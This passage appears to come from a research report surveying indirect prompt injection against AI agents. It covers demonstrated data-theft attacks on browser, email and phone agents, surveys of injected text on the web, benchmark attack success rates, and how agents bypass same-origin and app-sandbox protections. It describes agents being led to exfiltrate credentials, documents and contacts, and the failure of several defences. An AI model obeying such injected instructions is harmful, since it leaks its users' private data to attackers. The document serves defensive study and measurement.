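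| Planted history, Atlas | Browser history | Browsing history and signed-in GitHub account | Attacker's GitHub account | At most one click, then used the agent | Reported by Zenity; OpenAI retired Atlas in August 2026 |
| BragJack, five products | Malicious extension, posing as the user | Agent's access to email | Outside recipient | Had installed the extension | Patches from Google and Microsoft |

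Six of the seven attacks reached the private data through standing access to accounts where the user was already signed in. In the seventh, Comet took a local file, though it found the instruction to do so in the user's calendar account. A connector, such as the one between ChatGPT and Gmail, has the same effect here as a logged-in session. Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension* reports Zenity's finding that the Claude extension stayed logged in at all times and that users could not switch this off.

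Some of these permissions were far wider than the task required. Accepting a meeting does not require access to local files, and summarising an inbox does not require permission to share a Drive. ShadowLeak is harder to prevent by narrowing permissions, because the task itself was to read the mailbox. But the agent could have read it without being able to send data to an address supplied by a stranger.

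The attacks differed more in how the data got out. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the Comet attack all sent data out in a web address, while the GitHub attack gave an outsider access to the place where the data was already stored.

### Later leaks and disputed fixes

A patch for one attack has not prevented others on the same product. In June 2026, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that researchers had found a Copilot flaw exposing company files and login codes. In August, the security firm Varonis disclosed a chain of Copilot flaws that involved malicious links and false entries in Copilot's memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* says Microsoft patched the chain on its own servers. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods under the name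 ReLeak. The headline's use of the word "campaign" for ReLeak is not enough to establish that anyone has lost data.

Atlassian's assistant Rovo has had similar problems. Researchers at the security firm PromptArmor made it send Jira work-tracking tickets and documents from Confluence, Atlassian's shared workspace, to an attacker. According to PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, this happened despite the organisation's own controls on web search. In August, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that Atlassian had fixed a separate flaw, in which a single crafted link could make Rovo leak company data.

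In June 2026, LayerX, another security firm, got past the safeguards of six AI browsing tools and made all of them leak data. Most of the vendors had not fixed the problem when Horne (2026) reported it in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*.

Vendors and researchers sometimes disagree about whether a problem has been fixed. LayerX showed that an extension with no special permissions could direct Claude for Chrome to act in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions* dates LayerX's report to 27 April 2026 and Anthropic's patched version to 6 May.

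That same month, Manifold Security reported two more flaws through which an extension could imitate the user. Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and later closed both as resolved, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), but the researchers said the fix had addressed only some of the symptoms. Techlicious' *Claude for Chrome flaw lets rogue extension read Gmail* says that Anthropic had fixed neither flaw in eight subsequent versions, the last of them released on 7 July. Confirming that an attack no longer works therefore requires a new test, even after the vendor has closed the report.

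Researchers and vendors also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. In a statement Zenity released in March 2026, its chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, said of the Comet attacks, "This is not a bug", and described them as an inherent weakness of agents. Perplexity nevertheless treated the file theft as a critical flaw and changed its code. Both positions are reasonable, because no single patch can make a model reliably distinguish its user's words from a stranger's, but a vendor can decide whether the agent may open local files. OpenAI set a stricter test when it declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report on Atlas because it lacked a complete attack.

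### Attacks in the wild

The seven cases are demonstrations, and Radware and Zenity report no real victims. There is much less evidence about what attackers have done outside research.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described injected instructions it had found on live websites. Only one of its twelve examples was meant to obtain private data, in this case contact details from any company whose AI system read the page. Four others were meant to make an agent spend money, including one that requested a $5,000 transfer. The rest had aims such as promoting a betting site, deleting a database or getting a job applicant rated as highly qualified.

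In its wider data, Unit 42 classified 28.6% of the instructions as attempts to produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe in the middle of an answer. It classified another 14.2% as attempts to destroy data and 9.5% as attempts to get harmful content past an AI moderator. Data leakage was not among the largest categories.

Unit 42 rated severity by what each injected instruction was meant to do, because it had little information about which attempts succeeded. An instruction to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent with access to a database ever reads it. The team's most publicised example was a scam advertisement containing text addressed to AI systems that review adverts. Unit 42 called it the first reported case of its kind but knew of no confirmed success against a working review system.

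Two more surveys appeared in April 2026. Google searched a collection of two to three billion crawled pages per month, focusing on static sites such as blogs and forums and excluding social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The security company Forcepoint searched public sites for set phrases associated with injected instructions. Its report, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, includes attempts to steal API keys, the credentials programs use to access online services. These attempts are clearer evidence of intent to steal private data than most of Unit 42's examples.

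*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count. The study analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one affected page per 100,000 addresses. A few templates accounted for most of the instructions. The instructions' purposes included disrupting AI systems, improving somebody's reputation, detecting bots and protecting a site's content from them. Because some site owners were defending their own pages, a raw count of instructions would overstate the number of attacks.

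Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would obey the instructions that the team had found on public pages. In 5,200 experiments with 13 models, compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received pages as plain text. Models complied less often when the input preserved the page's structure. The results cover only instructions that people had left on public pages, many of them crude, and not ones that a researcher has refined against a particular product.

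### What such surveys can miss

A web crawler can find planted text on public pages, but not in private mailboxes, calendars or shared documents, where several of the demonstrated attacks began. It can also miss pages that require a login and text that an attacker shows only to a chosen target. A search for set phrases will miss instructions worded differently and may pick up harmless text. Unit 42's own article, for example, opens with a directive telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

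To establish that data was stolen, an investigator would need records of what the agent did, because finding an injected instruction does not show that an agent read it, obeyed it or had anything to send. In a case like ShadowLeak, those records would be on the vendor's computers.

*Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, October 2026) describes real phishing messages, found by the security company Barracuda, that addressed both the human recipient and any AI assistant that processed the mail. Some were written to make the assistant call the message legitimate or urgent. Another was written to add a false task to the assistant's summary, telling the user to change a supplier's payment details. The attackers wanted the assistant to mislead its user into making the payment, so the attack could work even if the assistant had no permission to send anything.

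Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are also developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents. These tools and the attempts on API keys show that attackers are interested in the method. They do not establish how often attackers have stolen data with it, and neither a survey of web pages nor a collection of phishing emails can measure that.

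## How often do current models obey injected instructions?

Controlled tests can measure how often an agent that reads an injected instruction carries it out, which surveys of the web cannot. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker reaches the goal. Published rates for models released since late 2025 run from 0% to more than 70%. Much of this spread comes from how the tests are run rather than from the models. Some testers give the attacker one attempt and others give hundreds, and some switch off safeguards that customers would have.

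### A public competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several of the labs whose models were tested. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, without knowing which model was which, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

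The competition had 41 scenarios. In eight of them, the agent operated a screen through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, using mock-ups of pages such as booking systems and approval workflows. In another 18, the agent had tools to call, and the remaining 15 involved programming. In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task and the attacker controlled one piece of content that the agent would read, such as an email or an advertisement. To succeed, the attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give a final answer that didn't reveal it. Some actions didn't involve stealing data, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read, so the rates measure how often agents obeyed injected instructions more than how often they leaked data.

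Attacks succeeded in 3.13% of attempts on computer-use agents, 4.82% on agents with tools and 2.51% on coding agents. Across all settings, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on both models succeeded more often when the models operated a screen than when they called tools (1.1% versus 0.6% for Opus 4.5, and 16.2% versus 8.9% for Gemini). More capable models were not reliably safer, and the developer's training seemed to matter more than general ability.

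These figures understate how often the models obeyed injected instructions, because an attack also had to stay hidden to count. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also passed the check on its final answer. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. For data leaks, the rate of harmful actions is more relevant, because a contract sent to a stranger has leaked even if the agent admits sending it.

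In other respects the competition favoured the attackers. They could read the conversation that led up to the attack and knew which action the agent had to take, which a real attacker would rarely know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn with the agent. However, the rates count every early draft that failed, which lowers them. When the organisers replayed 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. The few attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, which suggests that models from different developers share some weaknesses.

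### Developers' own tests

Anthropic publishes injection rates in its system cards, the test reports that accompany its new models. According to Superalign, an automated attacker called Shade succeeded against a computer-use agent running Claude Opus 4.6 without additional safeguards 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200 attempts. With safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

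Later models obeyed injected instructions much less often. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attempts against a computer-use agent succeeded 0.43% of the time with that model, and gives the same 17.8% for Opus 4.6. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that, in its tests of agents, Claude Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting injected instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for browser agents across 129 scenarios. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark that allowed 15 attempts, the rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

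If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, finding no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. However, attackers do not choose their attacks at random. Zenity presented its attack on Claude for Chrome the month after Opus 5 appeared, although it may have used an older model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection evaluation, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5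 has improved too.

Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 got better at resisting instructions in web pages and tool results, but worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste in. Pasted text is part of the user's own message, so it lacks the label that marks a web page as outside content.

### Mail and files on a desktop

A test from October 2026 comes closer to the supplier example, because its agents worked with a mail program and a file store. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, ran agents on a virtual Linux desktop with the mail program Thunderbird. The agents could also use private copies of web services, including the file store OwnCloud, the chat program RocketChat and a discussion forum. The team compared an ordinary computer-use agent with one protected by its own defence, SA-CUA,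 in three sets of tasks:

- 42 "avoidable" tasks, which the agent could complete without reading the injected instruction
- 65 "mixed" tasks, in which the instruction appeared among information the agent needed
- 78 "substituted value" tasks, in which the attacker replaced a detail the task depended on, such as the address of a colleague

The table gives results for two models, the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. The team ran each attack three times on Qwen and counted it as successful if any run succeeded, but ran each attack only once on GPT-5.6-Luna. The last two columns show how often the agent completed the user's task while under attack.

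| Tasks | Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SA-CUA | Task completed, no defence | Task completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | Qwen3.8-27B | 4.8% | 0% | 81.7% | 88.9% |
| Avoidable | GPT-5.6-Luna | 7.1% | 0% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Mixed | Qwen3.8-27B | 46.2% | 0% | 95.4% | 86.2% |
| Mixed | GPT-5.6-Luna | 38.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 81.5% |
| Substituted value | Qwen3.8-27B | 43.6% | 0% | 53.4% | 50.9% |
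| Substituted value | GPT-5.6-Luna | 38.5% | 0% | 60.3% | 69.2% |

The unprotected agents were five to ten times as likely to obey injected instructions when they had to use the attacker's content to complete the task. Both models usually ignored instructions unrelated to the task. A benchmark made up mostly of unrelated instructions would therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

SA-CUA divides the work between two models. The planner plans and acts but sees only the parts of the screen that outsiders cannot write to, while a second model reads the whole screen but cannot act. Before the planner can use a detail from an untrusted part of the screen in a consequential action, the system must check it against an independent source, such as the user's contact book.

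SA-CUA made the agent less useful. On 36 ordinary desktop tasks with no attack, both models completed 58.3% without SA-CUA, but with it Qwen completed 30.6% and GPT-5.6-Luna 38.9%. In successful runs, GPT-5.6-Luna also used 7.5 times as many tokens with SA-CUA as without it. The zeros in the table mean that no attacker took control of the agent's actions. Seip and colleagues do not guarantee confidentiality, and a protected agent could still disclose private information through its own mistake, for example in a public post.

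They also ran ten of the harder attacks on two Claude models through Anthropic's own interface, with its default safety classifiers on. Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. The cheaper Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by emailing a sales report to someone impersonating the colleague the user had meant it for. The user's task already required the agent to find the report and email it, so the agent used only permissions it needed. Ten attacks are too few to establish that Opus 5 is safe, since a model that obeyed 26% of such attacks would still resist all ten about one time in twenty.

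### Agents that are always on

OpenClaw is an agent that runs continuously on a user's machine, with lasting access to files, passwords and outside services. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested it and two related platforms. They put fake credentials containing unique markers in the agent's workspace, then searched nine output channels for the markers. A simulated version of Google's office services recorded every message or file the agent tried to send.

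Their 146 "cross-boundary" tasks tested whether the agent leaked credentials through channels such as mail, tool calls or its own log files. Another 100 tested whether the agent obeyed instructions in a document, email or file that the user had asked it to read. The table compares OpenClaw with SeClaw, a version with added security.

| Model | Credentials leaked, OpenClaw | Credentials leaked, SeClaw | Injected instruction obeyed, OpenClaw | Injected instruction obeyed, SeClaw |
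|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 60.3% | 30.1% | 65% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 14.4% | 61% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.5% | 50.0% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2% | 41.1% | 58% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 17.1% | 17% | 23% |

In many of the leak tasks, the user made a legitimate request and the agent included a password where it wasn't needed, so the leak rates don't measure theft by injected instruction. The injection rates don't measure exfiltration either, because the injections in most of those tasks were meant to change a decision or a detail of the agent's work. Only one of the five types also included an attempt to steal credentials.

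The leak rates also miss some partial leaks. Niu and colleagues gave each run a security score, where 1 meant nothing leaked and lower scores meant that more credentials, or more important ones, had leaked. Opus 4.6 averaged only 0.67 on OpenClaw, lower than the 8.2% of tasks counted as leaks could explain. On SeClaw its score rose to 0.94 but its leak rate doubled, so the score suggests that the added security helped while the leak rate suggests that it didn't.

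SeClaw reduced leaks by GPT-5.4 but increased them for both Gemini models, partly because it replaced free-form messages with forms that the model had to fill in. Gemini 3.1 Pro had left credentials out of its messages on OpenClaw, but on SeClaw it put them in the required fields.

### Why training and filters do not reach zero

Developers train models on examples of injected instructions and reward them for ignoring the instructions. They also use classifiers, separate models that scan incoming text or proposed actions for signs of an attack. Both methods generalise from examples, so they work best on similar attacks. Setting a stricter threshold for a classifier stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless pages.

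Ye and colleagues argue that current defences against injected instructions rely mostly on the model recognising a familiar type of malicious request, which would not help against an unfamiliar one. They distinguish this from a model recognising that the text came from a web page and therefore has no authority, which would protect it against new attacks as well as old ones.

In one test, an agent had to summarise a web page and could also run commands on a computer containing a file of secrets. An attack succeeded if the agent uploaded the file to an outside server. Ordinary injected instructions worked 0% to 2% of the time on every model but one, where they worked 26% of the time. An attack designed to make the model mistake the source of the text raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model. In a further 1,000 exfiltration attempts, the success rate rose from 2% when the model's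 internal activity showed the least confusion about the text's source to 70% when it showed the most.

The difference between ordinary and purpose-built attacks also explains why a defence can score well in its first published test and fail later. A fixed set of attacks tests a defence only against those attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes approach when an attempt fails. According to Dziemian and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that adaptive attacks could defeat defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. Ye and colleagues cite the same work as showing that human testers reached a 100% success rate against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores. These results mean that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how a defence will perform against a determined attacker, though they predate the 2026 models and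 do not mean that every attacker will succeed.

Attackers in the competition showed no sign of running out of weaknesses to exploit. The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, even for the models with the lowest attack success rates.

### From one exposure to a hundred

When Anthropic launched a version of its browser extension with Opus 4.5, it tested the extension against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The company wrote that even a 1% attack success rate "represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection.

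Suppose an agent obeys 1% of the injected instructions it reads, and reads 100 of them. If each exposure is independent, the chance that it resists them all is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that it obeys at least one is therefore

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If each exposure had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 exposures would be about 10%. An exposure means that the agent reads an actual attack, not just that it opens a page. Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions at roughly one in 100,000 web addresses, so an agent might take a very long time to reach 100 exposures through ordinary browsing. Someone who has the user's email address could produce that many in an afternoon by sending attacks for the agent to read.

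However, exposures may not be independent. If the same message arrives 100 times and the model reliably recognises it, the later copies add almost nothing to the risk. In the extreme case where 1% of attacks always work and the rest never do, repeating one randomly chosen attack 100 times still gives a 1% chance of success. Real models are less consistent, and some attacks that had succeeded in the competition failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model.

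Anthropic's figures show this kind of dependence. Shade's success rate against Opus 4.6 was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% after eight. *Prompt Injection Robustness* also gives results for Mythos Preview on another benchmark, where the rate was 0.6% with one attempt and 4.8% with 100, compared with about 45% if those attempts had been independent. Repeated attempts evidently tend to succeed in the same vulnerable scenarios and fail in the same resistant ones.

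Dependence between attempts can also push the risk above 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure may be more likely to succeed on later attempts, and one who varies the approach can look for different weaknesses. If the attacker has already refined the attack elsewhere, as Zenity's researchers did, the average success rate over those attempts would greatly understate the risk of a victim's first exposure.

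## Does the separation between sites and apps survive an agent?

An agent that obeys an injected instruction still has to move private data from one site or app to another, and browsers and phones have rules against such transfers. In two large tests published in 2026, agents moved the data even though the rules worked as designed. This happened because the rules restrict scripts and apps, while an agent operates pages and apps the way a person does.

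Under the same-origin policy, a browser won't let a page's scripts read data that belongs to a different site. The policy does not apply when a person copies text from one page and pastes it into another, because that person has chosen to move it. An agent moves text the same way a person does, so the browser never compares the two origins.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* distinguishes manual transfers, which the user performs or approves, from automated ones, which software performs without the user's involvement. By this definition, an agent's transfer violates the policy unless the user has approved it, even though the browser cannot tell manual transfers from automated ones.

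The University of Washington dates the policy to 1995, about three decades before browser agents. Browser extensions could already work across sites, but Lee, Keum and colleagues observe in *Site Isolation is Dead* that extensions did so only occasionally, whereas agents do it routinely.

### From one site to another

SOPBench, published in June 2026, measures how often agents carry private data between origins. The user first asks the agent to do an ordinary task on a page that contains private information, such as a bank account or a travel booking. The user then takes the agent to a page from a different origin and asks for another ordinary task, such as replying to a post. The second page contains an injected instruction to write the private information on that page.

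The private information comes from ten kinds of site: shops, banks, airlines, email, calendars, messages, personnel records, document stores, health insurers and pharmacies. It can go to five destinations, X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, which makes 50 combinations. To avoid exposing anyone's data, the researchers had GPT-5.4 generate imitations of these sites with fictional contents. The attacker either owns the destination page, as with a form, or can only post on it, as with a Reddit comment.

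A run counts as a violation only if the text the agent writes exactly matches the data the injected instruction targets. An agent that leaks half of an address or paraphrases a medical record gets the same score as one that leaks nothing. The published rates therefore probably understate how much private information leaked in these tests.

The researchers tested five agents: two older research systems (VisualWebArena and SeeAct), an open-source browser (BrowserOS), and two commercial products (Comet and Atlas). They ran each open-source agent 100 times on every combination, but ran the commercial ones only three times because a person had to operate them.

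In the combinations closest to the supplier example, the private data comes from a document store. The table gives the results for BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, Atlas with GPT-5.5 and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. An automated system produced the "refined" attacks by trying each draft on the agent in a complete run and then revising it. The researchers used these attacks only on the open-source agents.

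| Destination | BrowserOS, handwritten attack | BrowserOS, refined attack | Atlas, handwritten attack | Comet, handwritten attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 67% | 70% | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Discord | 66% | 85% | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GitHub | 83% | 87% | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Reddit | 20% | 45% | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Google Forms | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three runs are too few to estimate the leak rate for any single combination precisely. Two leaks in three runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The totals across all 50 combinations are more informative. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs (66%) and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 92 of 150 (61%). Comet had refused the simple instruction on Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test page, but the SOPBench researchers tailored their instructions to each destination.

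Handwritten attacks on BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 moved data to Google Forms far more often than to Reddit. Google Forms received the data every time from nine of the ten kinds of source, and 81% of the time from the tenth, personnel records. On Reddit, the rate ranged from 3% to 42%. This is probably because the attacker owns the whole form and the user has already asked the agent to fill it in, so the private data is just one more answer. On Reddit, the user wants a short public comment, and a stranger's address looks out of place.

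These rates are much higher than the 0.5% to 8.5% in Gray Swan's competition, which counted failed drafts and usually required the attack to stay hidden. The agent also has less to do in SOPBench. It has already read the private data at the user's request and is already on the destination page, so it only has to type the data in.

The imitation pages do not seem to explain the high rates. In a smaller test with saved copies of real pages, BrowserOS leaked the data in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and the combination. BrowserOS's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, warns about injected instructions, which may have helped a little. With GPT-5.4-mini, BrowserOS exceeded an 80% violation rate in 21 of the 50 combinations, compared with 32 for SeeAct.

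The researchers also tested five detectors of injected instructions on 100 malicious and 100 clean pages for each destination. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the malicious pages but raised false alarms on 6% to 44% of the clean ones. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the malicious pages, and DataSentinel missed every one on X and Discord. At these error rates, a browser would either let many attacks through or interrupt its users on a large share of harmless pages.

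### Leaks without an attacker

Some transfers in SOPBench needed no injected instruction. The researchers embedded a page containing private data as a frame inside a page of a different origin. The user then made a harmless request, such as to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box. BrowserOS copied private data from the frame into the outer page in 100% of runs, with all three models and every combination tested.

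The agent did what the user had asked, but data leaked because the browser separates content by site, while the user sees a single window and may not know that part of it belongs to another site. Whether the transfer was unauthorised is debatable, because the user asked for a summary of everything but had not knowingly agreed to give one site's data to another.

The 100% figure applies only to this arrangement. When the agent visited the same kinds of pages one after another, with no frame and no injected instruction, the researchers observed no violations. The private data was still in the agent's history, but nothing prompted the agent to use it. Frames that contain secrets are also uncommon on the real web.

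A detector of malicious text cannot prevent this kind of leak because there is no malicious text to find. The researchers' defence, SOPGuard, instead tracks which origin each piece of data came from.

### From one app to another

Phones keep apps apart in two main ways. A sandbox gives each app private storage that other apps cannot open. An app also needs the user's permission to access shared resources such as contacts, photos and location. That permission can cover a whole category, such as every contact, or only the items the user selects, such as one photo.

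*Who Asked for My Data?* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a malicious app could use an agent to obtain data that these protections would otherwise deny it. In the paper's main example, the user asks the agent to check the status of a refund in a shopping app. The app displays a message saying it must verify the user's contacts before it can show the status. The user never mentioned contacts, and checking a refund doesn't require them.

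The attacker controls the shopping app but not the agent, the phone's operating system or the app that holds the private data. The message is an injected instruction, but the attacker can also program the app to withhold the refund status until it receives the data. If the agent ignores the message, the app repeats it and the task stalls.

Wu and colleagues identify three patterns by which the data can then reach the malicious app.

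| Pattern | What the agent does | What the malicious app gets | What the phone still enforces | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-entering | Reads data in another app and types it into the malicious one | The text the agent typed | The app cannot open the other app's storage and gains no permission | 95.09% |
| Sharing | Uses a share or copy function and selects the malicious app as the recipient | The whole shared item | The app cannot read the source for itself | 93.79% |
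| Granting access | Approves the malicious app's request for permission | Its own access to the data | The app can read only what its permission covers | 94.51% |

The researchers demonstrated each pattern with a well-known app. In the re-entering demonstration, the agent opened the payment app Alipay, read a transaction's details and typed them into the malicious app. Alipay's sandbox remained intact, but it protects stored files, not what appears on the screen.

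The agent used sharing to send a travel note from Google Keep to the malicious app. The note contained dates, a home address, and a contact's name and telephone number. Sharing can expose more than re-entering the data because the phone delivers the complete item, including any parts the agent has not read.

The agent gave the malicious app access to Google Contacts by pressing "Allow" when the app requested permission. The app could then read the names and numbers itself, and could continue to do so after the task ended, until the permission expired or someone withdrew it. The permission system worked correctly here too, but it took the agent's button press as a sign of what the user wanted.

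### How often the phone attacks worked

To choose the data, Wu and colleagues collected 103 candidates from the developer documentation for Android, iOS and Huawei's HarmonyOS, then reduced them to 11 categories, including contacts, calendars, photos, documents, location and health records. They combined the categories with the three patterns and kept only the combinations for which the phone offered a route. This left 83 scenarios: 34 on Android, 28 on iOS and 21 on HarmonyOS.

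The team built a test system called MobiBound to run them. Of the nine agents tested, all nine worked on Android, seven on iOS and four on HarmonyOS. Each ran every applicable scenario five times with each of five models, which gives

(34 × 9 + 28 × 7 + 21 × 4) × 5 × 5 = 14,650 runs.

The attack succeeded in 13,835 runs, or 94.44%. A run counted as a success only if the specified data reached the malicious app. In scenarios that involved granting access, the app also had to use its new permission to read the data, so the agent's approval alone did not count.

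Attack success rates were similar on all three platforms, at 94.01% on Android, 94.43% on iOS and 96.00% on HarmonyOS. The choice of agent also made little difference. Rates varied more by model, from 81.77% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 98.91% for DeepSeek V4. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked the data in 96.83% of runs.

Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are smaller and cheaper than their developers' leading models, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones. Haiku 4.5 is also more than a year old, and Pogorelec reports that its successor, Haiku 5.5, resists injected instructions better.

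In 458 of the 815 unsuccessful runs, the agent ran out of steps or got stuck repeating an action, often after it had begun to follow the app's instructions. It explicitly refused in 274 runs, and cancelled the operation or denied a permission in the other 83. Agents therefore declined the request in only 357 of 14,650 runs, or about 2.4%. An agent that made fewer mistakes but was no better at recognising an unauthorised request would have leaked more data.

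Security scanners flagged none of the 83 malicious app packages that Wu and colleagues tested. The team submitted all 83 to VirusTotal, VirSCAN and Hybrid Analysis, and the 62 for Android and iOS to MobSF, which does not support HarmonyOS packages. The apps contain ordinary forms, permission requests and sharing functions, while the agent moves the data. The team did not submit the apps to public app stores, so the results do not show whether a store's review would have stopped them.

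### How much of this depends on controlling the app

To find out what made the attacks work, Wu and colleagues removed parts of 391 attacks that had succeeded on one agent, Open-AutoGLM. When the app displayed its demand but let the task continue without the data, 51.92% of the attacks still succeeded. When the app blocked the task without explaining what it wanted, only 1.79% did.

An attacker who can only post text on a page or send an email does not control the agent's task. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weaker kind of attacker on Android, with injected instructions placed in emails, texts, web pages, social posts, stored files and tool output across 142 tasks in 13 real apps. Attacks fully or partly succeeded in 40.4% to 66.9% of the runs in which the agent reached the malicious content, depending on the agent. The 51.92% that Wu and colleagues measured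 without control of the task falls within this range, although the two studies used different models and Chen and colleagues also counted harms other than leaks.

MAI-UI-8B, a small model that specialises in operating phones, had the lowest rate in the test, 40.4%. That rate excludes the 53 of 142 tasks in which it failed to reach the malicious content. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate and failed to reach the content in only 12 tasks. Like the MobiBound failures, this suggests that an agent may escape an attack because it cannot complete the steps that lead to it.

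### What reduced the leaks on phones

Wu and colleagues tested several defences on Open-AutoGLM, running each of the 83 scenarios once with each of the five models. The simplest defence added a restriction to the user's request, telling the agent to use only the current app's existing data and permissions, grant no new permissions, and take no personal data from other apps. Others put general security advice in the system prompt or checked the agent's actions against the user's task.

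| Defence | Re-entering | Sharing | Granting access | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.55% | 93.33% | 94.71% | 94.22% |
| Restriction in the user's request | 76.36% | 73.33% | 14.71% | 50.12% |
| Advice in the system prompt | 91.82% | 94.07% | 94.12% | 93.49% |
| Both of these | 67.27% | 71.85% | 20.00% | 49.40% |
| Check that actions fit the task | 94.55% | 93.33% | 44.12% | 73.49% |
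| Check on permissions and data transfers | 80.00% | 81.48% | 44.12% | 65.78% |

The user's restriction had the largest effect of any single defence in the table, mainly by stopping agents from granting access. Agents still broke the rule against taking data from other apps in about three-quarters of the re-entering and sharing runs. Approving a permission is a distinct action that the rule names. Re-entering data means reading and typing, which an agent does in almost every task, and the malicious app had presented it as part of the current task.

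The restriction would be awkward in daily use. An agent asked to copy a flight number from an email into a calendar has to take data from another app. The rule would have to change with the task, and users would have to remember to write it.

Advice in the system prompt made almost no difference, but Chen and colleagues had more success with a system prompt that told the model to treat content from the phone's apps as untrusted. It reduced attack success from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Many of the agents that resisted then failed to finish the user's task. For Qwen, the number of such runs rose from 2 to 20.

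The prompts may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Wu and colleagues' prompt told the agent to use only necessary data and permissions, but an agent could still decide that the data was necessary because the app would not continue without it. Chen and colleagues' prompt addressed the source of the instruction. Their attackers also could not block the task, so an agent could ignore them and continue.

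The check that compared actions with the user's task blocked about half of the attempts to grant access but stopped no additional attempts to re-enter or share data. Opening another app and reading from it can look like a reasonable step in checking a refund's status. The check on permissions and data transfers did somewhat better, but four out of five attempts to re-enter or share data still succeeded.

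Wu and colleagues also tried to hide the private data from the agent. This test had its own baseline because it used only GPT-5.6 Luna and apps that the team had built, whose screens it could protect. It also excluded the scenarios in which the agent granted access, since they do not depend on the agent seeing the data. Blocking screenshots reduced success from 98.50% to 54.00% overall, but the results varied by platform:

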